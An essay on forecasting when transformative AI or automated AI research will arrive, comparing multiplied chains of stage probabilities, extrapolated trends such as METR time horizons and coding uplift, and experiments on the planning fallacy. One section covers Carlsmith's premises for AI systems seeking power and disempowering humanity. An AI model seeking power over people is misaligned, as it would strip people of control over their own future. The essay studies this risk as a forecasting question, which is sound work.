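Suppose a forecaster thinks a technology is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each of ten stages has a 98% chance of success if it is easy and a 60% chance if it is hard. Before any stage has been attempted, each has a 79% chance, and multiplying these ten figures gives 9%. But the true chance of passing all ten is 41%, because early successes make it more likely that the technology is easy. The chain rule uses the chance of passing each stage given success at all the earlier ones, which rises from 79% at the first stage to 84% at the second and about 98% at the tenth.

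Even careful forecasters can miss a shared cause of this kind. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that his figures were already conditional. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that they implied only about a 3% chance that a body would be frozen and kept frozen properly. If that happened, cryonics might have become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. Kaufman would then have to revise nearly all of his later figures.

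If AI keeps reaching milestones that a sceptic doubted, the sceptic should also give more weight to the people who predicted them, even without understanding their reasons. This is hard to allow for in advance, when the sceptic is estimating the probability of the eighth stage while still doubting the first.

### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

The bioinformatician Ari Allyn-Feuer and the OpenAI engineer Ted Sanders applied this approach to AI in detail in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). They wrote it for a contest whose judges put the probability between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took human cost to be $25 an hour and required the AI to be already in use on a large scale. They listed ten conditions and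 gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones held.

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI | 90% | 95% |
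| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 98% |
| All conditions | 0.4% | 41% |

They anticipated the charge that their framework was a trick. They answered that their steps were generic enough to cover many routes and that their figures were conditional. For instance, they expected a world close to AGI to build chip factories much faster than today's world does. They also offered the 41% for 2100 as proof that the method can give high answers. That figure shows that they were willing to use high probabilities, but not whether they allowed enough for shared causes in the shorter-term forecast.

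Critics found specific probabilities that did not account for earlier steps in the chain. The 30% risk of derailment by war comes largely from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's AI chips. But that step assumes the world has already expanded chip production enormously, so Taiwan should matter less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this a great criticism and acknowledged that they might have stayed too close to today's distribution of factories.

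The conditions can also make up for one another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips the world needs, and a more capable AI can manage with clumsier robots. One critic compared the method to adding five random quantities, each as likely to be above its average as below it, and asking how likely the total is to be above average. The chance is one half, but requiring all five to be above average gives one in 32. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had used conditional probabilities. That doesn't meet the objection, because conditional probabilities give the chance that all five are high, and the total can be high even if some of them are low. But their cost estimate did allow for such trade-offs, by weighing better software against better hardware in a single calculation.

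The list also includes five events that could slow AI down and none that could speed it up. A critic suggested adding an international race, scientific help from an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of putting a delayed world back on schedule, the total probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it rises to about 3%. The critic admitted that a world running decades late would be hard to put back on schedule. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had not assigned these events explicit probabilities, and agreed that including them was reasonable.

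The writer Gwern generalises this objection in *Technology Forecasting*, arguing that a technology succeeds if any one approach to it works. Even if critics of early aviation had proved that nobody would ever copy a bird's wing, balloons, propellers and jets would still have got people into the air. The Manhattan Project pursued several methods of producing bomb material in parallel because each looked likely to fail and it needed only one to work. Gwern therefore thinks that few of the steps on a typical list are necessary.

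This directly answers the claim that planners overlook more obstacles than shortcuts. A planner can list the steps of the current method, but not those of a method nobody has invented. Gwern accepts a chain of requirements in two cases: when a law of physics rules out every route, and when all routes pass through the same difficult step. For example, breeding better genomes by repeatedly selecting embryos depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm, and there is probably only one good way to do that. Assembling a genome from scratch has many competing methods, so Gwern expects it to arrive first.

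### What has happened to the doubtful conditions

Running cost was the condition that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted most. They estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, which would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on 2023 chips. Critics replied that by this reasoning, matching human vision should take millions of times more computing power than anyone had ever used, yet computers already matched people on many visual tests. This reply has become more convincing, because the brain was a poor guide to what AI would need for a good deal of programming and other office work. AI now does that work for much less than $25 an hour, although chips are nowhere near 100,000 times better value than in 2023.

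They gave 40% to the condition about learning speed, because people learn a profession through decades of practice, one attempt after another. They reasoned that if AI had to learn the same way, a system invented shortly before 2043 would not become a chemist or a lawyer until about 2073. Companies have instead trained models on huge collections of text and let many copies practise at once, which takes months. Sanders replied to critics that gathering real-world experience was the slow part, as with self-driving cars, and that nobody could be certain AI would learn from as few examples as people do.

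Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's doubts about physical and less orderly work have held up better. In 2023 they listed driving, walking and radiology among the tasks AI had failed to master despite heavy investment. Waymo has since carried paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, though they had said that commercial success this decade wouldn't surprise them. Radiologists still have jobs ten years after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode from the careers research organisation 80,000 Hours, the presenter lists complex real-world tasks among the remaining gaps. He describes experiments in which AIs manage a real café and a shop, where they have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

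The 2043 forecast is still unresolved, and it concerns nearly all human work. Automated AI research needs no robots, and a company could profitably pay far more than $25 an hour for it, so several of the ten conditions don't apply. It might also make the others easier to meet, since AI that does research could improve algorithms, chips and robots together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this possibility and thought it unlikely to matter before 2043. They pointed out that computers have helped to design chips for decades without any sudden jump in progress, and that early AGI would be expensive and unreliable. In the discussion that followed, the biggest disagreement was over how fast AI would improve itself.

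### Different lists for the same event

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six premises to estimate the risk that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070, and arrived at about 5%. The forecaster Molly Hickman later assigned her own probabilities to the same six premises (Hickman, in *How Not To Predict The Future*).

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Hickman |
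|---|---|---|
| People can build sufficiently powerful AI | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 95% |
| Safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones | 40% | 80% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power over people | 65% | 60% |
| They succeed in disempowering humanity | 40% | 55% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% |
| All six | 5% | 16% |

Carlsmith soon decided that his 5% estimate for catastrophe was too low. He had put a 65% chance on the arrival of AI systems better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, so his estimate implied that, if they did arrive, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out well. He didn't expect to feel that confident when faced with such a system. He had missed this error while going through the premises one at a time, and found it by assuming the first stage and judging everything after it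 as a whole.

Lifland objected to the structure of Carlsmith's list, in which there is a single path to disaster and humanity is safe if any step fails. One could equally list the few ways things could go well and require one of them to happen for humanity to be safe, which might produce a much higher estimate of the risk.

Since 2022, the first two premises have become much easier to believe. Companies are competing to build AI agents, and 80,000 Hours reports that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. Raising both premises to 100% and leaving the others unchanged increases Carlsmith's product from 5% to 10%. The remaining premises, about whether AI will seek power and get it, were the ones he doubted most, and they are still disputed.

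Hickman also tried a colleague's shorter list, which covers whether AI will have the motive, the means and the opportunity to cause doom, and whether all three will coincide. She got 1.7%, about a tenth of her answer with the longer list, mostly because she gave AI only a 10% chance of having the means. So the wording of each stage can matter more than the number of stages.

A long list can also make an event look too likely, if any one item on it is enough to cause the event. Ten independent routes with a 20% chance each give an 89% chance that at least one works. In September 2022 Hickman estimated whether Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She listed ways he might leave, such as death, retirement, removal or a change of title, and gave each a small probability. These added up to a 28% chance of his leaving, while other forecasters on the same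 platform put it at 6%. He stayed, and Hickman concluded that she had failed to notice how easily she could think of more ways, and how hard it is to judge very small probabilities.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, and suggested that a neutral starting guess for the probability of transformative AGI might therefore be 2 in 22, or 9%. They pointed out that someone who described two futures without it and 20 with it could argue for 91%.

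The same applies to forecasts of AI research. They will tend to be too late if the forecaster lists everything that AI must learn to do and requires all of it, but too early if the forecaster lists many possible breakthroughs, any of which would be enough.

### Evidence on breaking up a judgement

Yudkowsky called multiplying the probabilities of stages "a doomed methodology" and advised against ever using it. Before anyone called the method a fallacy, Kaufman wanted to see more examples of it and find out whether they had been useful. In the same discussion, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. Businesses also use it to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product. But businesses can measure how many people get through each stage, which nobody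 can do for inventions that don't exist yet.

The experimental evidence is mostly about estimating quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) compared direct guesses with estimates people made by multiplying several parts. Breaking up the problem improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but otherwise it often made the estimates worse. People have little intuition for numbers in the millions, and when they multiply quantities, one guess that is too high can offset another that is too low. In a chain of probabilities, the errors don't offset each other if people underestimate the probability of every stage.

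In a 2006 review of research on forecasting by judgement, Lawrence and colleagues found surprisingly little work on decomposition, and only a few studies that compared it with judging the whole at once. In one, Edmundson (1990) had people extend a series of past figures by estimating the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. Their forecasts were more accurate than forecasts made by judging the series as a whole. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson (2005) found a similar benefit when several special events had disturbed a series and people estimated each event's effect separately.

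None of these experiments tested the method that Silver, Carlsmith, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used, in which forecasters multiply the probabilities of events that must all happen. Experiments on time estimates didn't test it either, because people in them add up the times for each part. In a small trial, four forecasters who spent 20 minutes on each question could make 70 forecasts in about six hours each, half with a list of stages and half without. So few forecasts would reveal only a large difference in accuracy.

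Until somebody runs such a trial, the most relevant finding may be a warning from Goodwin and Wright (1993), repeated in the 2006 review, that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the separate judgements are more complex or less familiar than the original one, or if there are so many that people get tired. The later terms of a long chain are complex and unfamiliar. For instance, to estimate the risk that war derails AGI, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to imagine a world with AGI algorithms, cheap robots and vastly more chip factories, and then judge how likely its governments were to go to war.

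## The view that trends already contain the hidden steps

A forecaster can also extend a trend instead of listing steps. Suppose AI has improved at programming at a steady pace for several years. During that time, companies had to clean data, repair failed training runs, wait for chips and solve unforeseen problems. All of this took time, so the measured pace already reflects it. A forecaster who extends the trend allows for similar work and delays in the future without naming them, and doesn't risk underestimating a chain of probabilities.

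This view is probably the best answer to the objection that coarse forecasts leave out steps. But the forecaster must still decide how far the trend has to go before AI research is automated, and the past pace accounts for unlisted work only to the extent that such work has already caused delays.

### Judging a project by its plan or by similar projects

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster can use. For a forecast of a new novel's sales, "singular" information covers the novel's author, style and plot, while "distributional" information covers how well other novels have sold. They found that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is sparse and unreliable.

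They blamed this habit for the planning fallacy. When a builder thinks only about the plan, the estimate leaves out late deliveries, strikes and storms. Each is unlikely, but with ten possible mishaps at a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Adding some time for delays rarely helps enough, because people stay too close to their original figure. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long such projects usually last, without trying to work out how this one might go wrong. Earlier builders had strikes and storms too, so their completion times include those delays. The later paper *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* calls judging a project by its own plan the "inside view" and traces overly optimistic forecasts to it.

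Extending a trend is similar to following this advice, except that there are no completed projects in automated AI research to consult. Kahneman and Tversky recognised that some problems are like this, and gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example. Forecasters can use a reference class of completed projects to see how often projects stall near the end, and also to correct an estimate made from a plan. A trend records a single unfinished project, so it shows only how much unlisted work has slowed that project so far.

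### Three trends

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues used three trends to estimate when an automated coder, able to replace a company's programmers, would arrive.

The oldest of the three is the time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives them software tasks and compares their success with how long the tasks take skilled people. An AI that completes 80% of the tasks that take people an hour has an 80% time horizon of one hour. Lifland extends this trend over effective compute rather than calendar time. On AXRP, he explained that spending on chips and the number of researchers have been growing at rates that can't last, while AI that helps with research could speed up progress. If a company's inputs grow more slowly, his forecast slows too.

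Coding uplift measures how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the forecasters extend the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is now 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

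Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The next table shows how the date changes if one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
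| Automated coder needs 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Automated coder needs 100 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

Large errors in the starting and final uplift move the date by a year or less, because each doubling takes only five months. This is a strength of the method, but the evidence for its inputs is poor. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise between a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low, and a survey in which Anthropic's employees reported about 4. The growth rate comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The earlier figure is a median from a group chosen for heavy use of the company's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. Taken at face value, they imply a doubling every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later model was unusually strong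 for its date, and then to 5, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions.

Lifland and colleagues fitted a curve relating the leading AI developer's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the score has been rising by about 15 points a year. They then guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is useful because customers pay for AI to do real work, which includes steps that no test covers. However, it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues expected revenue growth to slow, and used a current rate of five to seven times a year.

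### Whether the three trends are independent

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods "gave basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they implied, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident.

The agreement deserves only a little weight. The forecasters use each trend to estimate the effective compute that an automated coder requires, then enter that estimate into the same model. If the model has the wrong growth rate for computing power, or overstates how much AI speeds up research, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. The trends also describe the same few companies over the same few years. Lifland and colleagues concede that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift calculation before setting his own uplift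 inputs.

The forecasts depended more on the forecaster than on the trend chosen. Lifland and colleagues had the same three methods available, but their final medians were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Some of this spread comes from adjustments they made outside the model, such as Lifland's allowance for unknown faults. Kokotajlo made almost no adjustment. His median is earlier than the simple calculation's May 2028 partly because the doubling time in the full model shortens as AI takes over more of the coding.

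### Deciding where the trend has to end

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster has to decide what level is high enough, and this decision brings unlisted work back into the forecast. The clearest case is the model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with AI 2027. Lifland thought an AI could do all the coding at an AI company once it could reliably complete real projects that take excellent programmers six months, but he set the requirement on METR's tests at ten years.

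Lifland had several reasons for the increase. Real projects often lack the quick, clear feedback that the test tasks provide, which he guessed was the most important difference. The people METR timed were competent but not the best in the world, and they didn't know the code. In one comparison, such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as people who knew it. Lifland also considered that some of the tests are stricter than real work, which would be a reason to lower the requirement.

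In effect, this twentyfold increase is an estimate of the work that METR's tests leave out. It adds about 19 months at the 4.5-month doubling time that Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic assumed. Lifland was extremely unsure of the requirement, and his 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic, then a part-time intern at METR, extended the same trend but required a time horizon of only a month and a half, an eightieth of Lifland's ten years. He pointed out that the human testers had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes by METR's method, so an AI might surpass people long before it reached ten years.

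Lifland gave more weight to another method in the same forecast, which starts from a benchmark and estimates the remaining gaps one by one. He thought modeling the gaps explicitly was more useful than including them in the required time horizon. So he still needed a list of gaps, at least for the work that the tests don't measure.

The forecasters have also changed the requirement based on their impressions. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo reduced his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that removes about six months from the forecast. He based this revision, which may well be sensible, on his judgement of one model rather than on the trend.

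By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. This was one reason they came to prefer uplift, whose end point is less uncertain. Uplift is also measured on real work at AI companies, so whatever slows programmers there today lowers the measurement.

### The shape of the curve

On AXRP, Lifland named the required level and the shape of the curve as the two biggest limitations of forecasting from time horizons. He gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant, 45% to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic gave the same three possibilities 50%, 40% and 10%.

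The dates below show the effect of this choice, starting from their 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. The calculation leaves out any help from AI in research and the time needed to make a capable AI cheaper and faster.

| Time horizon required | Each doubling takes 10% longer | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
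| 1.5 months | February 2031 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 6 months | March 2033 | September 2029 | November 2027 |
| 10 years | March 2039 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

If growth is exponential, raising the required time horizon from six months to ten years delays the forecast date by 19 months. On the faster curve, the delay is only five months. Unlisted work that raises the required time horizon therefore has little effect on a forecast that uses the faster curve.

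A physicist who blogs under the name titotal criticised this part of the model in June 2025. On the faster curve, the doubling times form a series with a finite sum:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever its starting value. Titotal objected that the date would be the same even if AI could currently handle only tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds. He also argued that many curves fit the past data, and that the assumption of faster-than-exponential growth had too much influence on the result.

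AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted some of this criticism. Titotal had found a programming error, and correcting it made Lifland's median for the time horizon method nine months later. That correction and others, many suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and reduced the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also agreed that many lines fit the data. But they argued that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, which they consider worse.

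They answered the nanosecond example by arguing that the difficulty of doubling the time horizon depends on how capable the AI already is, so a forecaster who assumes a much weaker AI should also assume that its first doubling takes longer. This is reasonable, but the forecast still depends heavily on how much less time each doubling takes than the one before, which nobody has measured. If the reduction is 8% instead of 10%, the time horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. If it is 5%, that happens in September 2032.

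Lifland and Kokotajlo defend faster-than-exponential growth mainly on conceptual grounds, and agree that the recent acceleration in the data is weak evidence for it. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. This is a good argument that the change will happen eventually, but it doesn't show when. They grant that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the time horizon becomes infinite, though they think this unlikely.

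They also argue that long tasks have more in common with one another than short tasks do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks requires many separate pieces of knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires better planning and error correction, which help with nearly everything. In effect, they claim that few of the unlisted steps in very long projects demand a new skill. Someone who expects long projects to keep producing new kinds of difficulty would draw a flatter curve through the same data points.

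Lifland tried to measure his intuition by comparing how hard different jumps would be, before he knew what his answers implied for the model. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. He used 8% in the next model because 30% fit the past poorly and seemed too aggressive. By the time of his AXRP interview, he gave faster-than-exponential growth a 90% probability, twice his original figure.

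### Work that the past pace doesn't include

Most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite way to check the result. A trend in such tasks could continue for years while AI lagged behind on vaguer work. Jurkovic estimated the lag from METR's own comparison of tidy and messy tasks. On messy tasks shorter than an hour, the best model in early 2025 succeeded about 60% of the time. AI had passed that rate on tidy tasks 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the lag was seven months. If the lag stays constant, a forecaster can add it to the date projected from the trend, but two comparisons aren't enough to tell whether it will.

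Even a measurement taken from real work can miss a step that has not yet become important. Halstead raised this possibility in the August 2026 update, where he suspected that AI's poor judgement and unreliable behaviour ("epistemics and alignment") might be the last obstacle to an automated coder. These problems already reduce uplift, so their effect should be "priced into the uplift trend". But if judgement and reliability improve more slowly than technical skill, and technical skill can't make up for the shortfall, the trend could slow once they become the main constraint.

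A calculation shows how late the warning could come. Suppose that AI never speeds up 10% of programmers' original work, and that its speed advantage on the other 90%, again measured as the speedup minus 1, doubles every five months. Today's uplift is 2 in both columns.

| Months from now | Uplift if Kokotajlo's trend continues | Uplift if 10% of the work stays at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
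| 5 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 9 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 17 | 7.0 |

A survey of employees couldn't distinguish 2.8 from 3. After 20 months the difference is obvious, but by then the automated coder is almost finished in the original forecast. In the second column, uplift can never exceed 10. The AI Futures Project's full model excludes this outcome because Lifland and colleagues assume that AI will eventually do every coding task. They find it unrealistic that some tasks would never be automated. They are probably right, but if AI took even two more years to learn the remaining tasks, the delay would still be long.

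Retraining is a similar case. The past trend in time horizons includes the months that companies spent training each model, because METR can test a model only after it has been trained. If AI makes all other research much faster, training runs will take up a larger share of the time, and the past trend will no longer reflect how much they slow progress. All three trends also end with the automation of coding. To get from there to a superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues still need a model of takeoff, with its own milestones and estimates of research taste.

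A trend becomes harder to measure as it approaches the level that matters. By March 2026, AI could do nearly all of METR's existing tasks, and few of the remaining ones were long enough to separate the best models. METR's Ajeya Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at four months per doubling.

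Past trends can also leave out new causes of faster progress. In January 2026, Cotra extended the long-run trend, added a little for a possible acceleration, and predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought this was much too conservative. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI.

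## Does breaking a task into parts lengthen time estimates and improve them?

If forecasters predict progress that is too fast because they forget steps, listing the steps of a task should make their time estimates longer and more accurate. Nobody can check this on automated AI research yet, but psychologists can check it on tasks that take minutes or weeks. Listing the steps often lengthens estimates. It is less clear whether it makes them more accurate, partly because many of the experiments never measured how long the task took.

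### How people misjudge time

Most people underestimate how long ordinary tasks will take, an error known as the planning fallacy. In a pilot test for *The effects of previous misestimation of task duration*, König, Wirz and colleagues had 19 people assemble an 81-piece Lego bird from instructions. On average, they predicted it would take 17 minutes, but it took 25. Afterwards they thought it had taken only 23, so faulty memories of earlier tasks may be one source of the fallacy. In the main experiment, 63 students did two unrelated tasks, building the bird and colouring in a dinosaur. Students who had to estimate how long the first task had taken underestimated the second one less than the other students did.

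People seem to be worse at predicting when they will finish than at predicting how many hours they will work. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, asked online workers to name a project of their own that was due within two weeks. The 125 people who had completed theirs by the follow-up had expected to finish an average of 3.25 days before the deadline but finished 2.15 days before it. They had expected to work an average of 17.4 hours and reported working 17.3. Other commitments, interruptions and procrastination can delay a project without adding any work to it. A list of subtasks covers the work but may omit whatever made these people late.

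### Experiments in which listing lengthened estimates

The best-known evidence on listing a task's parts comes from *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, by Kruger and Evans (2004). In five experiments, they asked some participants for a prediction straight away and had others think through the parts of the task first. In one, participants predicted how many days their Christmas shopping would take, and those who first listed the people they planned to buy presents for gave longer predictions. In another, those who first listed the steps of formatting a document, such as adding italics and special characters, also predicted a longer time. Other tasks included preparing food and getting ready for a date. *Improving Time Estimation in Witness Memory* reports that thinking about the parts reduced bias for both of these.

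Listing a task's parts had less effect when the task had few parts. This fits Kruger and Evans's explanation, taken from research on probability judgements, that people don't spontaneously think of every part of a complicated task, and a list reminds them of what they missed.

The longer predictions were also less biased, meaning that the average prediction was closer to the average time taken. But Peetz, Buehler and colleagues point out in *Bigger Not Better* that listing a task's parts did not usually make predictions better at distinguishing people who would be slow from those who would be quick. They also note that Kruger and Evans's participants always underestimated to begin with, so anything that lengthened their predictions, even a rule to add 20%, could have made them look more accurate.

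Researchers have also asked for a separate time for each part and added up the answers. In all three experiments that Forsyth and Burt reported in 2008, the times people allocated to the subtasks added up to significantly more than the time they allocated to the whole task, a result known as the "segmentation effect". Rounding might have caused this, because somebody who rounds each of ten three-minute jobs up to five minutes gets 50 minutes instead of 30. In the third experiment, participants therefore marked a point on a time line instead of giving a number. The sum was still larger, so rounding is probably not the explanation.

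Kruger and Evans's participants could choose any total after looking at their list, whereas Forsyth and Burt's totals were the sum of the estimates for each part. A small overestimate of every part would therefore inflate Forsyth and Burt's total, without anyone checking whether it was plausible.

### The effect depends on which parts the list names

In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas showed that naming a task's parts can also shorten an estimate. They adapted two of Kruger and Evans's tasks, but named some of the parts themselves instead of asking participants to list the parts.

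In the first study, students at the University of Trento saw a formatted and an unformatted version of a dictionary entry and estimated how long they would take to make the unformatted one match. Some read that the job included "adding italics and boldface", and others that it included adding special phonetic characters, which a separate group had rated as slower and harder. In the later studies, students imagined coming home from a run at noon and preparing for a seven o'clock date. Some read about an activity at the start of the preparations and others about one at the end.

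| Task | Part named | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting a text (152 students) | None | 8.5 minutes |
| | Italics and boldface | 6.2 minutes |
| | Phonetic characters | 12.7 minutes |
| Preparing for a date (101 students) | None | 58 minutes |
| | Taking off running clothes | 74 minutes |
| | Putting on the chosen clothes | 49 minutes |
| Preparing for a date (125 students) | None | 49 minutes |
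| | Taking a shower | 65 minutes |
| | Getting dressed | 58 minutes |

The averages for the date give men and women equal weight, because women expected to take much longer and greatly outnumbered the men.

Naming slow parts produced longer estimates than naming quick ones, and naming an early part produced longer estimates than naming a late one. But only the students who read about italics and boldface differed significantly from those who saw no named parts, giving shorter estimates. The differences in the last experiment were not statistically significant. Hadjichristidis and colleagues had predicted this, because people think of taking a shower and getting dressed anyway.

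Forgetting parts of the task can't explain why reading about taking off running clothes had a larger effect than reading about putting on clean ones. Students who mentioned undressing allowed about four minutes for it, yet the two groups' estimates differed by 26 minutes. The students who read about the last activity also didn't leave out earlier ones. They listed slightly more activities than the students who saw no named parts, but allowed about nine minutes for each instead of 13.

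Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people use a named part as a point of reference and imagine what comes after it in more detail than what comes before. In a version of the experiment with 67 people in Leeds, those who read about the first activity said they had pictured the preparations more fully (7.3 on an 11-point scale, against 5.6). This explanation still needs a direct test, for example with an activity from the middle of the sequence.

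Participants in these experiments never formatted the text or went on the date, so we can't tell which estimates were most accurate. The experiments do show that a list can change an estimate by directing attention, even if it doesn't remind people of anything they had forgotten. A forecaster who reads a list of the slowest jobs in AI research may therefore give a later date for the same research than one who reads an equally long list of quick jobs.

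### Experiments in which listing did not help

Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, randomly assigned workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to one of two surveys, one of which had them break down a to-do list. The workers did so, but Huang found no significant reduction in the planning fallacy. Breaking down the list may have had no effect, or the effect may have been too small for the survey to detect.

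Wiese and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Byram in 1997, in which a similar strategy also didn't help. Buehler and Griffin found in 2003 that planning in detail can even make predictions worse. In a study of Christmas shopping described in the essay *Planning Fallacy*, people who simply made a prediction expected to finish four days before Christmas, and people who first worked out a detailed plan expected to finish even earlier. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas.

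Kruger and Evans's Christmas shoppers became less optimistic after making a list, so the two results look contradictory. The difference may come from what people wrote down. A list of people who need presents shows how much there is to do, whereas a plan of where and when to shop describes everything going well. If this explanation is right, a forecaster who writes out a detailed path to automated AI research without setbacks might predict an earlier date than one who writes nothing.

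*Completion Time Estimates Under Epistemic versus Aleatory Uncertainty* (Carney and Ülkümen, 2023) offers another explanation for the mixed results. The paper distinguishes uncertainty about chance events, such as a coin toss, from uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the answer to a quiz question. If people think chance decides how long a task takes, every extra step is another opportunity for something to go wrong, but if they think the time depends on knowledge or skill, extra steps may seem like additional helpful instructions.

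In Carney and Ülkümen's first study, 303 online workers each named an upcoming project, estimated how many days and steps it would take, and rated what kind of uncertainty it involved. A higher number of steps was correlated with longer time estimates when people thought the project depended heavily on chance, and with shorter ones when they thought it depended on knowledge. The second study was an experiment in which 1,150 people estimated the cooking time for a recipe. Participants first read an article that presented cooking as either a game of chance or a game of skill, then saw the same instructions written as either 5 steps or 15. The 15-step version produced significantly longer estimates only among people who had read that cooking was a game of chance.

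Carney and Ülkümen registered their analysis in advance and had a large sample, but the difference between the two articles' effects was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). They did not measure how long anything took, so they could compare the lengths of estimates but not their accuracy.

In five studies, Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, also found that breaking a task into steps lengthened time predictions less if the task was in the distant future. Moher attributes the weaker effect to people thinking about the steps of distant tasks more abstractly.

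### Longer estimates that were not better

Breaking something into parts can lengthen estimates even when there are no steps to forget. Liu, Li and Sun (2014), in *Unpacking a time interval lengthens its perceived temporal distance*, asked people to judge the length of the same period with or without a breakdown into parts. People who saw the parts judged it to be longer.

A researcher needs some predictions that are too low and others that are about right to test whether listing improves predictions or merely increases them. Peetz and colleagues did this with predictions of spending instead of time. They had already observed that people underestimate what they will spend in a week but are fairly accurate about what they will spend on a particular event. Some participants listed their expected expenses before predicting the total, while the others listed them afterwards. All later reported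 what they had spent.

| Period or event | Listed afterwards: predicted | Listed afterwards: spent | Listed first: predicted | Listed first: spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week (first study) | $83 | $131 | $170 | $173 |
| A weekend | $60 | $73 | $117 | $79 |
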